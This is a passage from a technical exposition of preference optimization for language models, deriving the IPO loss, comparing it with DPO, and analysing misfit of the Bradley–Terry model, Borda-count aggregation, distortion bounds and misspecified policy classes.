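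Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy can raise or lower a reference probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 but 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the bound restrains the policy only if β is fairly large.

A developer could estimate the win rates and maximize the objective by reinforcement learning. To avoid this, Azar and colleagues turn the formula for π* into equations that a policy must satisfy. Write

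u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

for the log-ratio of a policy. Dividing the formula for π*(y) by the one for π*(y′) and taking logarithms removes the unknown rescaling factor. A policy with the right support is optimal if and only if, for every pair of responses,

u(y) − u(y′) = (p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ))/β.

These are the root-finding equations. The left side, the log-ratio gap, needs only the four log-probabilities that DPO uses. Squaring the error in each equation and averaging over pairs gives the exact loss:

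L(π) = E[(u(y) − u(y′) − (p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ))/β)²], with y and y′ from μ.

This loss still contains the win rates, which nobody has observed. The dataset has only a label I for each pair, equal to 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′. Azar and colleagues put this label in place of the difference in win rates:

L_s(π) = E[(u(y) − u(y′) − I/β)²].

Each recorded comparison can enter this average twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and once as (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. Using both orders reduces the variance of the estimate and makes the formula simpler. With d = u(y_w) − u(y_l), the average of the two terms is

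½ · [(d − 1/β)² + d²] = (d − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss that people use in practice:

L_IPO(π) = E[(u(y_w) − u(y_l) − 1/(2β))²].

IPO regresses every log-ratio gap to the same target, 1/(2β). Once a gap exceeds the target, the gradient pushes it back down, whereas the DPO gradient on a one-sided pair only shrinks toward zero.

Papers define β differently, so comparing its values across them requires checking each convention. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes the squared loss with a target of 1/β, so its β is twice the one used here. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so its target is β/2.

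### Why a single label can replace a difference in win rates

Azar and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that replacing the difference in win rates with I changes the loss only by a constant that does not depend on π, even though the average of I for a given pair can differ from the difference in win rates. That average is p*(y ≻ y′). In the running example, it is 0.8 for the best summary against the worst, while their win rates differ by only 0.32.

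To prove it, write q(y) for the win rate p*(y ≻ μ) and expand both squares. The term E[(u(y) − u(y′))²] appears in both, and the terms without u do not depend on the policy. It remains to show that the cross terms agree:

E[(u(y) − u(y′)) · I] = E[(u(y) − u(y′)) · (q(y) − q(y′))].

On the left, hold y fixed and average over y′. The label then averages to q(y), so the first part is E[u(y)q(y)]. Next, hold y′ fixed and average over y. The label averages to 1 − q(y′), so the second part is E[u(y′)(1 − q(y′))]. Since y and y′ have the same distribution, subtracting gives

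E[u(y) · (2q(y) − 1)].

On the right, multiply out the brackets. The two products in which u and q belong to the same response give 2E[u(y)q(y)]. The two mixed products give −2E[u(y)] · E[q(y)], because y and y′ are independent. The average win rate of μ against itself is one half, so the right side is 2E[u(y)q(y)] − E[u(y)], which is the same expression. Collecting the remaining terms gives the constant:

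L_s(π) − L(π) = (½ − 2 · Var_μ(q))/β².

The proof uses the sampling assumption on both sides. Independence splits the mixed products, and identical distributions allow y and y′ to be swapped. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) states the condition explicitly when defining the population loss. A dataset violates it if it pairs a strong model's responses with a weak model's, or compares some pairs more often than independent draws would. The IPO loss can still be computed on such data, but its minimizer need not be the policy in the derivation.

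The proof does not depend on what kind of function u is, so Proposition 3 holds for a network as well as a table, provided the policy and the reference policy both give positive probability to every response μ can produce.

### The unique minimum and the freedom it assumes

Since π* satisfies every root-finding equation, L(π*) = 0. Azar and colleagues' Theorem 2 adds that L has no other minimum, global or local. The theorem assumes that μ and π_ref have the same support, and it takes Π to be the set of all policies with that support. (If μ misses a response, many policies can share the minimum.)

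The proof describes a policy by its logits s(y), one real number per response, with π(y) proportional to exp(s(y)). Then u(y) − u(y′) equals s(y) − s(y′) plus a known constant, so the loss is a quadratic function of the logits. Its second-order part is

Σ μ(y)μ(y′)(s(y) − s(y′))²,

summed over all pairs, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, and a convex function has no local minimum that is not also global. The sum is zero only if all the entries of s are equal, so the loss is flat in just one direction, the one that adds the same number to every logit. Moving in that direction leaves the policy unchanged, so the minimizing policy is unique.

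This argument varies each logit independently, which only a tabular policy allows. Chen and colleagues assume the same in their version of the closed form, where each of K candidate responses has its own logit. A network's weights determine all the logits together. The logit vectors it can reach generally form a curved surface, and a convex function restricted to such a surface can have several minima.

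A class with one weight θ can show this. In this example, there are three responses, the reference policy and μ are uniform, and raters are indifferent between all three responses, so π* is also uniform. The class multiplies the reference probabilities by e^θ, e^(−θ) and e^(2 − 2θ²), then rescales them to sum to 1. The loss is 1.78 at θ = 0 and falls to its minimum of 1.08 at both θ = 0.79 and θ = −0.79. The corresponding policies are (0.46, 0.10, 0.44) and (0.10, 0.46, 0.44), which rank the first two responses in opposite orders even though raters have no preference between them.

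Part of the theorem still holds for a policy class that, unlike this one, contains π*. Under the support condition, L(π) = 0 only if π = π*, so π* is the only global minimizer in such a class, though other local minima can remain. Tang and colleagues give an example with responses on a line, where the reference policy is a mixture of three bell curves and the trainable policy is the same mixture shifted by an amount c. They study the average of ½(u(y) − u(y′))² over pairs from μ, which is half the exact IPO loss when raters are indifferent. This average is zero at c = 0, where the policy equals the reference, but it has other local minima far from c = 0. Gradient descent from a poor starting point could stop at one of them. Fine-tuning usually starts at π_ref, which is a good starting point if β is large but a less certain one if β is small.

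For the log-linear class, the loss remains convex in the weights because u(y) equals θ · φ(y) plus a constant, which makes the loss quadratic in the weights as well as in the logits. Hu and colleagues caution that constraints added during training can weaken the link to the original objective in both IPO and DPO.

### IPO as a least-squares fit

A second way to write the loss shows what IPO does in any class. If Y and Y′ are independent draws of the same quantity, then E[(Y − Y′)²] = 2 · Var(Y). Tang and colleagues use this identity for the regularizing part of the loss. Applied to the quantity u(y) − p*(y ≻ μ)/β, it covers the whole of it:

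L(π) = 2 · Var_μ[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − p*(y ≻ μ)/β],

averaged over prompts when there is more than one. A variance is the smallest mean squared error that a constant can achieve. Minimizing L over any class Π therefore means fitting the log-ratio to the win rate divided by β by least squares, with a free constant for each prompt and with responses weighted by how often μ produces them. This needs the same support and sampling conditions as Proposition 3, but neither the Bradley–Terry model nor realizability.

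The weights matter when the fit is imperfect, just as coverage matters for a learned reward. With μ = (0.01, 0.49, 0.50), an error of 1 in the vague summary's log-ratio adds 0.02 to the loss, while the same error for the short, accurate summary adds 0.5.

The objective that IPO started from counts these errors differently. By line 2 of the DPO derivation, a policy falls short of the optimum by

β · E[log(π(y)/π*(y))], with y from π.

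The loss is 2 · Var_μ[log(π(y)/π*(y))]. Both the loss and the gap between the policy's objective and its maximum are zero at π*. For other policies, the gap is an average over the policy's own responses, while the loss is a variance over the data. The policy with the lowest loss in a restricted class may therefore not be the one with the best objective.

Tang and colleagues measured a version of this difference in a language model they trained to summarize text. With the squared loss, they tracked the KL divergence from the reference policy and the squared penalty, which is the average of ½(u(y) − u(y′))² on the dataset. The two rose together while the policy stayed close to its starting point, with the KL divergence roughly ten times the squared penalty. At small β, where the policy moved further, they were less closely related. A low squared penalty on the data is therefore weak evidence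 of a low KL divergence for a policy that has moved far. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point to one reason in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. The loss controls the ratio of two probabilities, so both can fall by the same factor without changing the ratio.

Realizability also means something different for IPO than for DPO, because the two methods have different optimal policies. The earlier one-weight class with the factors 1, e^θ and e^(2θ) contains DPO's optimum because the rewards of the three summaries are evenly spaced. It does not contain IPO's optimum under the data policy (0.01, 0.49, 0.50), because the gaps between neighbouring win rates are 0.150 and 0.166, and no single θ reproduces both. The least-squares fit sets θ to 0.165/β, close to the 0.166/β that would fit the two summaries that make up 99 percent of the data.

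The example also shows that IPO's optimum, unlike DPO's, depends on μ even when Bradley–Terry holds. Under a uniform μ, both gaps would be 0.156. Chen and colleagues prove that sampling more from the better responses widens a gap if the preferences meet a certain condition. The condition holds here for the upper gap but not the lower one. They also prove that under Bradley–Terry preferences, a response with a higher reward gets at least as high a log-ratio relative to the reference policy, whatever μ is.

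### Two responses and a certain preference

The smallest case shows the effect of a bounded Ψ most clearly. Suppose there are two responses, μ and π_ref are uniform, and every rater prefers y₁. The win rates are 3/4 and 1/4. The log-ratio gap at IPO's optimum is therefore 1/(2β), and

π*(y₁) = σ(1/(2β)).

This is 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. DPO's loss has no minimizer here, and training drives π(y₁) towards 1 for every β.

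If a share p of raters prefers y₁, the gap at the optimum is (p − ½)/β for IPO and log(p/(1 − p))/β for DPO. The resulting probabilities of y₁ are:

| Raters who prefer y₁ | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

At β = 10, DPO's penalty still has a strong effect when 99.9 percent of raters agree. It fails completely only when the labels are unanimous, so the argument against DPO is strongest for small samples, where unanimity is common, and weaker for preferences that are truly lopsided. The table also shows that β has a different scale in each method. Near an even split, the log-odds are about 4(p − ½), so IPO needs about a quarter of DPO's β to move the policy equally far.

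Because IPO limits how far the policy moves from the reference, it can fail to correct a pair that the reference ranks wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss on a pair still ranks it wrongly if log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) is below −1/(2β). For example, if the reference gives the better response a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, IPO at β = 1 raises the better response only to 0.15, even if raters are unanimous. The better response ranks first only if β is below 0.23.

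With one label per pair, a policy trained with IPO also learns less about raters than the derivation suggests. A flexible policy can reach a gap of exactly 1/(2β) on every training pair, whether 51 or 99 percent of raters would have agreed with the label. Win rates affect the policy only if it has to compromise between comparisons that share a response, or generalizes from one prompt to others. IPO still limits how far a single label can move the policy, even if the label is unreliable.

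### The experiments on small problems

Azar and colleagues tested the overfitting argument on problems with one free logit per response. The best-known problem uses a dataset, D1, with three comparisons, in which y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c and y_a beats y_c. They trained the three logits for 18,000 steps using Adam, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. At every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always outputs y_a. IPO's policy stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large.

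Under IPO, the three gaps cannot all equal 1/(2β), because the gap between y_a and y_c is the sum of the other two. The least-squares solution has a gap of 1/(3β) between each pair of neighbours, which gives the policy (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) at β = 1 and (0.96, 0.03, 0.001) at β = 0.1.

Tang and colleagues repeated the D1 experiment with six losses. The policy converged to y_a even at β = 1 under DPO's logistic loss and two others with a similar tail, but not under the squared loss or two losses that stop decreasing once the gap is large enough. Hu and colleagues instead drew the preference labels from a Bradley–Terry model in which the three responses have strengths 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so no preference was certain. With these labels, both the DPO and IPO policies approached the reference policy at large β and put all their probability on the best response at very small β. DPO's failure on D1 therefore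 comes from combining unanimous labels with a loss that keeps decreasing as the gap grows.

Azar and colleagues also ran a larger test that better resembles language modelling, where most responses appear rarely. They sampled 1,000 comparisons among 1,000 responses that raters were indifferent between, so each response appeared about twice. The correct policy is uniform. DPO put most of the probability on a few responses that had happened to win and reduced the probability of some losing responses to about e^(−57). Raising β did little to help. IPO came close to uniform at large β. In a variant with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, but IPO needed only a fraction of the comparisons. These tests favour IPO because, when raters are indifferent, the best policy is the reference policy and stronger regularization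 can only help.

### Four responses that do not fit a reward

Azar and colleagues' last example is meant to show that the two methods can choose different responses. Each row of the table gives the probabilities that raters prefer that row's response to each of the four. The last two columns give the average log-odds and the rewards of the best Bradley–Terry fit, both calculated for a uniform μ.

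| | vs y₁ | vs y₂ | vs y₃ | vs y₄ | Row sum | Average log-odds | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 | −1.15 | −0.54 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

They report that, at β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, IPO picks y₄ and DPO picks y₁, and they explain DPO's choice by y₁'s 99 percent win over y₂. The IPO result is correct: y₄ has the highest win rate, and the optimum gives it a probability of 0.78. The DPO result does not follow from the population loss if each pair appears equally often. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

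E[σ(r(y) − r(y′))] = p*(y ≻ μ), with y′ from μ.

The left side increases with r(y), so the fitted rewards are in the same order as the win rates. For a uniform μ, this is the order of the row sums. DPO's optimum therefore also puts the most probability on y₄, above 0.999.

The argument holds for any μ with full support, as long as the two responses are drawn independently and a best fit exists. Tabular DPO and IPO then always order the responses the same way relative to the reference policy and differ only in the spacing. The explanation based on the 99 percent win fits the log-odds version of ΨPO better, since there the win does lift y₁ much closer to y₄. But that version agrees with DPO only under Bradley–Terry, which these preferences violate, and even in that version y₁ would come first only if it beat y₂ more than 99.6 percent of the time. The reported result could come from a dataset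 with far more comparisons of y₁ and y₂ than of the other pairs, or from stopping training early. The example is not evidence that the DPO and IPO objectives rank different responses first.

### Results with language models

The small problems show how the losses behave when every logit is free. Tang and colleagues trained neural policies on summarization with six losses, including DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss, and varied both β and the length of training. An 11-billion-weight preference model labelled the training data and judged the results. All six losses reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences from the starting model. The squared loss did best at β near 1, and most of the others did best nearer 10. Theory also predicts a lower best β for the squared loss, but only by a factor of two relative to the logistic loss in their convention. In another test, which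 used human-labelled comparisons and a different language model as the judge, the choice of β again mattered more than the choice of loss.

Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using fixed training settings for all methods. Average accuracy over a set of benchmarks rose from 0.583 to 0.620 with DPO and to 0.591 with IPO. IPO's smaller gain may only reflect a stronger effective penalty, since the same β does not restrain the model equally under both methods. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on mathematics and then ran preference training on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, fell from 0.648 to 0.589 with DPO and to 0.585 with IPO. If IPO's bounded objective had protected the model's earlier abilities, accuracy should have fallen less with IPO than with DPO.

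## When preferences do not fit a single score

DPO and IPO both compare two responses by subtracting one number from another. In DPO the number is the implicit reward, and in IPO it is the log-ratio u(y). Write s(y) for either one. For any three responses,

[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0,

whatever the weights of the network. Human preferences need not obey such a rule, and when they do not, a larger network cannot fit them either.

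Under Bradley–Terry, score differences are log-odds, so two of the preferences among three responses determine the third, as with the three summaries. If raters prefer A to B and B to C 70 percent of the time, each preference has log-odds of ln(7/3) = 0.85, and the log-odds of A over C must be 1.69, which corresponds to a preference rate of 84.5 percent. If raters actually prefer A to C 60 percent of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates, even though the majority still consistently ranks A above B and B above C. A cycle, like the one among y₁, y₂ and y₃ in Azar and colleagues' four-response example, is the extreme case of this mismatch.

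For IPO, the best gap on a single pair is (p − ½)/β, where p is the share of raters who prefer the first response. Gaps add, so if 70 percent of raters prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C, an exact fit on every pair requires 90 percent to prefer A to C. Bradley–Terry implies about 84 percent, so even Bradley–Terry preferences usually fail to fit the IPO loss pair by pair. The derivation still holds because it targets differences in win rates, and the differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A always sum to zero.

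Pooled preferences can fail to fit a single Bradley–Terry model even if every rater follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose half the raters place A three units of reward above B and are indifferent between B and C, while the other half are indifferent between A and B and place B three units above C. Together, they prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, B to C 73 percent and A to C 95 percent. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures would imply 88 percent for the third. The discrepancy arises because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve.

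### The triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure the misfit with a quantity they call the triangle-curl. Let f*(y, y′) be the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′. Then

curl(y₁, y₂, y₃) = f*(y₁, y₂) + f*(y₂, y₃) + f*(y₃, y₁),

and the triangle-curl is the average of its square,

I = E[curl(y₁, y₂, y₃)²],

over prompts and over three independent draws from μ. It is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds for almost all the pairs that μ can produce. In the example with 70, 70 and 60 percent, the curl of A, B and C is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.29. Under a uniform μ, three draws are all different two times in nine, and the curl is zero whenever a response repeats, so I = 0.37.

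Their Theorem 9 converts this number into a loss. Let L* be the lowest population loss that any predictor could reach if it were free to treat each pair separately. Let S be a class of score functions, and write Δs for the difference s(y) − s(y′). Then

inf L(Δs) − L* ≤ ⅛ · inf E[(Δs − Δs*)²] + I/24,

where both infima run over s in S, and s*(y) is the average log-odds of y against a response from μ. The first term depends on how closely the class can approximate s*. The second depends only on the preferences and on μ.

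The constant 1/24 is the product of ⅛ and ⅓. The logistic loss has a second derivative of at most ¼, so the excess loss on a pair is at most ⅛ of the squared error in its log-odds. The score difference closest to f* in mean square is Δs*, and the error f* − Δs* has mean square I/3.

A lower bound holds under a further assumption. If every preference probability, and every probability that the scores in S predict, lies between δ and 1 − δ, then

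inf L(Δs) − L* ≥ δ²I/6.

In the example, the best-fitting rewards are 0.417, 0 and −0.417. They predict 60 percent for the neighbouring pairs and 70 percent for A against C, but in the data these percentages are almost swapped. The excess loss is 0.0138, which lies between the lower bound of 0.0055 (with δ just under 0.3) and the upper bound of 0.0154. An intermediate step in the proof has a larger constant, δ(1 − δ)/6, which raises the lower bound to 0.0129. The triangle-curl therefore estimates the excess loss accurately here. It is less accurate when preferences or predictions are close to certain, because the two preference terms in the theorem differ by a factor of 1/(4δ²).

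Theorem 11 applies these bounds to feedforward networks that compute a score and use it to tilt the reference policy. For a network whose depth and width grow with L₀ and N₀, the excess loss is at most

K · (L₀N₀)^(−4a/d) + I/24.

Here K is a constant, d is the number of dimensions in which the prompt and response are encoded, and a, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth s* is. Enlarging the network can make the first term arbitrarily small but does not change the second. Even with the best smoothness, a = 1, halving the first term when d = 100 requires multiplying L₀N₀ by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The lower bound still holds if the preferences are bounded away from 0 and 1 and the network clips its scores to an interval [−B, B]. But δ must then be below σ(−2B), which is 0.018 at B = 2, and the upper and lower preference terms differ by a factor of about 770.

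Theorem 12 adds sampling error. For the clipped network with the lowest loss on n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − α,

excess loss ≤ K · (L₀N₀)^(−4a/d) + I/24 + 8R + 2M · √(log(2/α)/(2n)),

where M = log(1 + e^(2B)), and R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of how well its scores can fit random labels. With B = 2, α = 0.05 and 100,000 comparisons, the last term alone is 0.035, more than twice the 0.0154 from the preferences in the example. It takes about half a million comparisons to bring the two level.

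All these results assume that the log-odds are square-integrable, which rules out unanimous preferences. They also assume that the order in which raters see the two responses does not affect which one they prefer, and that both responses are independent draws from the same distribution.

Wills and colleagues also use the excess loss to bound the policy's accuracy, which they define as the share of comparisons in which the policy, relative to the reference policy, shifts the odds towards the response that the rater preferred. This accuracy is at most √(2 · excess loss) below the best achievable. For an excess loss of 0.0154, the bound is 17.5 percentage points. The actual shortfall in the example is zero, because the fitted rewards order every pair as the majority does.

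A policy with perfect accuracy can still favour a worse response that the reference policy strongly favoured, or shift probability to responses that no rater compared. Accuracy is also averaged over pairs from μ, so it does not directly test the responses the trained policy generates.

Limits of the network and limits of the preferences can also interact. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's excess loss exactly into a part due to its features and a part due to preferences that no reward fits. If the features are so coarse that the three responses in a cycle look identical, the model predicts 50 percent for every pair. A constant reward fits that prediction perfectly, so the second part is zero and the loss from the cycle is counted in the first. With better features, the second part reappears because the model can represent the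 conflict among raters, but still no reward can fit it.

### What a tabular policy learns instead

When no score fits but the DPO loss still has a minimizer, the first-order condition from the four-response example applies. The fitted rewards predict each response's win rate against μ exactly, so they order the responses by win rate. DPO can thus predict the wrong probability for every pair, as with the preferences of 70, 70 and 60 percent, and still match each response's win rate. IPO's log-ratio u(y) is the win rate divided by β, plus a constant.

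In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the ordering result for reward models trained on uniformly chosen pairs. They note that the average win rate is the Borda count, a long-studied voting rule. Their proof also covers a loss with a small penalty on large rewards. This loss always has a minimizer, so the ordering holds for unanimous preferences too.

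A win rate depends on the opponents. In the example, A's win rate exceeds B's by

0.2 · μ(A) + 0.2 · μ(B) − 0.1 · μ(C).

B does better against C than A does, so B overtakes A once C makes up more than two thirds of the data. The table compares a uniform μ with μ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), using a uniform reference policy. IPO's β is a quarter of DPO's to make the two comparable.

| Response | Win rate, uniform μ | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.25 | Win rate, mostly C | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.25 |
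|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The raters are the same in both halves of the table, and most of them prefer A to each of the other two responses. But when the data is mostly C, both losses favour B, and lowering β would concentrate the policy further on B. This could not happen under Bradley–Terry, because win rates would then rank the responses in the same order as their rewards for any μ. A developer who changes the model that generates the responses, or adds many paraphrases of one response, may change which response the losses favour even if people's preferences stay the same.

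If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, even the win-rate rule fails, since each response then meets its own set of opponents. A more general description comes from Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They show that, for any way of choosing pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus a multiple of

E[KL(p*(y ≻ y′) ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)))],

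where the KL divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions and the average weights each pair by how often it appears. The fit is best where the data are densest and sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs.

They tested this on synthetic data by altering Bradley–Terry preferences so that no score fitted them exactly, while the best-fitting score stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to that best fit on both the original and the altered data. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points on the original data and 6.6 points on the altered data. More data brought the scores closer to the best fit, but much of the error in the probabilities remained.

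Pukdee and colleagues also show that preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with the score log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), if, for each prompt, the preferred response comes from a distribution p₊ and the other response comes independently from p₋. Conversely, any Bradley–Terry preferences could have arisen this way. This covers datasets that always take the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. DPO's tabular optimum on such data is proportional to π_ref(y) · (p₊(y)/p₋(y))^(1/β). A perfect Bradley–Terry fit can therefore result from how the developers built the dataset, without any human judgement. Editing a bad response to produce a good one breaks the independence and may break the fit.

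Their finite-sample bound assumes Bradley–Terry data and a class that contains the true score. The mean squared error of the learned score differences is then at most of order

(1/λ) · (R + M · √(log(2/α)/n)).

R again stands for the complexity of the class, and M for a constant that depends on the range of the scores. The connectivity λ compares how much two scores in the class differ on the training pairs with how much they differ on the responses of interest. When few comparisons link two groups of responses, λ is small and the bound is weak.

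### What pooling costs the raters

The win rate measures how many raters prefer a response, but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20 percent gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80 percent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so a policy trained with either loss will learn to leave it out.

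The learned rewards provably rank responses in the same order as average utility if the raters' deviations from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Without this condition, the two orders can differ even if a majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. A better loss cannot fix this in general, because every deterministic method that learns from anonymous comparisons will rank responses wrongly by average utility for some population, even with unlimited data.

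Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the size of the loss. In their model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows Bradley–Terry with a temperature b, so that the preference for y over y′ has probability σ(b(u(y) − u(y′))). The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. Define

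D(b) = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(b) when there are many responses. The proof balances a small minority who value one response highly against a large majority who slightly prefer all the others. Every pair then splits 50–50, so no method can tell from the data which response the minority values. As the KL penalty vanishes, tabular DPO, IPO and two-stage RLHF all pick the response with the highest win rate, a rule whose distortion is at most D(b)².

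| b | Strongest possible preference | D(b), limit for any method | D(b)², bound for the win-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large b, the true worst case of the win-rate rule is at least about b, which is twice the limit for any method. Gölz and colleagues show that a method based on a game between policies attains D(b) exactly, even with a bound on the KL divergence.

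With such a limit, the worst case for RLHF and DPO grows exponentially in b. The construction uses three responses, A, B and C. Most comparisons include C, but the reference policy almost never writes it, so the policy can effectively choose only between A and B. A small minority strongly prefers B, while everyone else likes C best and mildly prefers A to B. Because A and B are mostly compared with C, the minority's strong votes for B over C outweigh the small advantage A gets from the majority, which dislikes it slightly less than B. B therefore gets the higher fitted reward, and the policy moves to it even though A has the higher average utility. At b = 4.6, a minority of just over 3.3 percent is enough, and A then has about 6.4 times the average utility of B. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it also applies to IPO.

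This result depends on a data policy that differs greatly from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two are the same, as in the original DPO recipe. They also show that if the pairs are not independent draws, the distortion of RLHF is unbounded, even for a fixed b.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling in a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs containing a safe and a harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training. A reward model trained on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful response in 3.7 percent of pairs, compared with 25.1 percent for one trained on both kinds of data. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness,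 while the combined model was right 68.2 percent of the time. Some of the increase in harmful preferences therefore comes from learning two goals at once, and the experiment does not isolate the share due to the Borda count.

### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry can be a sensible working model even when it is false. If the aim is high average utility, the limit D(b) applies to every method that uses one comparison per rater, so a more flexible preference model cannot remove it. At b = 1, where raters choose the response they prefer at most 73 percent of the time, the win-rate rule with no KL penalty loses at most 15 percent of the achievable average utility. The Bradley–Terry loss is also convex in the scores, and the model gives each response the single reward that two-stage RLHF needs for training.

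Developers also have to consider sampling error alongside misfit. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the Bradley–Terry model and use a second, more flexible preference model only to reduce the variance of the fit. Their method relies on knowing the policy that generated the responses. They split the trained policy's expected shortfall in reward into a part that remains at the best Bradley–Terry fit, a part due to variance, and a smaller remainder. Their method reduces only the part due to variance, yet its responses won 77 to 81 percent of comparisons with those of standard methods on the HH-RLHF data. In their theory, the variance reduction vanishes for large samples when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so the gain is a hint that the model was wrong for these data but still useful.

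Ye and colleagues cite studies from 1954, 1969 and 1970 as evidence that people's preferences are intransitive. Those studies cannot have involved text from language models, so we cannot infer from them how large the triangle-curl is for the comparisons that laboratories collect today.

Switching to IPO solves this problem only partly, if at all. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) classes IPO as robust to a wrong preference model but sensitive to a wrong reference policy. That robustness means IPO still aims at the win rate against μ when Bradley–Terry fails. Whether this win rate is worth maximizing depends on the responses in μ. In the example with mostly C in the data, IPO chose B, as DPO did.

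## When the policy class does not contain the optimum

When the policy class Π does not contain the optimal policy π*, DPO can return a worse policy than the one it started from, even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited and training finds the global minimum. RLHF and DPO each return the policy in Π closest to π*, but they measure closeness differently.

### How each method picks a substitute

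RLHF with the true reward picks the policy in Π with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), by line 2 of the DPO derivation. This KL is an average over the policy's own responses. If Π contains the reference policy, the chosen policy's expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, because the penalty in J is zero for π_ref and never negative for other policies.

Measuring closeness this way penalizes a policy only lightly for leaving out responses that π* would often write. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five outputs, three of which are valid and earn a reward of 1. One candidate policy is valid 93 percent of the time and keeps the valid outputs in the reference policy's proportions. Another is valid 98 percent of the time but writes the same output 88 percent of the time. J is higher for the second policy once β falls below about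 0.064. Dymetman argues that when the class lacks the ideal policy, lowering β tends to push training towards ever fewer outputs. The RLHF optimum is therefore a fair standard only for someone who wants what J measures.

DPO fits rewards instead. By Proposition 1 of Gopalan and colleagues, it picks the policy in Π that minimizes

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(σ(Δr) ‖ σ(Δr̂)).

Here n(x, y, y′) is the number of labels on the pair, Δr is the true difference in reward, and Δr̂ is the difference in the policy's implicit rewards. This is the weighted fit that Pukdee and colleagues found for reward models, limited to rewards that the policy class can express. If Π contains π*, every term is zero at π*, so the weights don't matter. If Π does not contain π*, the weights determine which errors remain in the policy that DPO fits.

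The two choices sometimes agree. When β is large, the best policy stays near π_ref, and Gopalan and colleagues expand J to second order around it. For a log-linear class with one weight θ and one feature φ, the result is

θ ≈ Cov(φ, r)/(β · Var(φ)),

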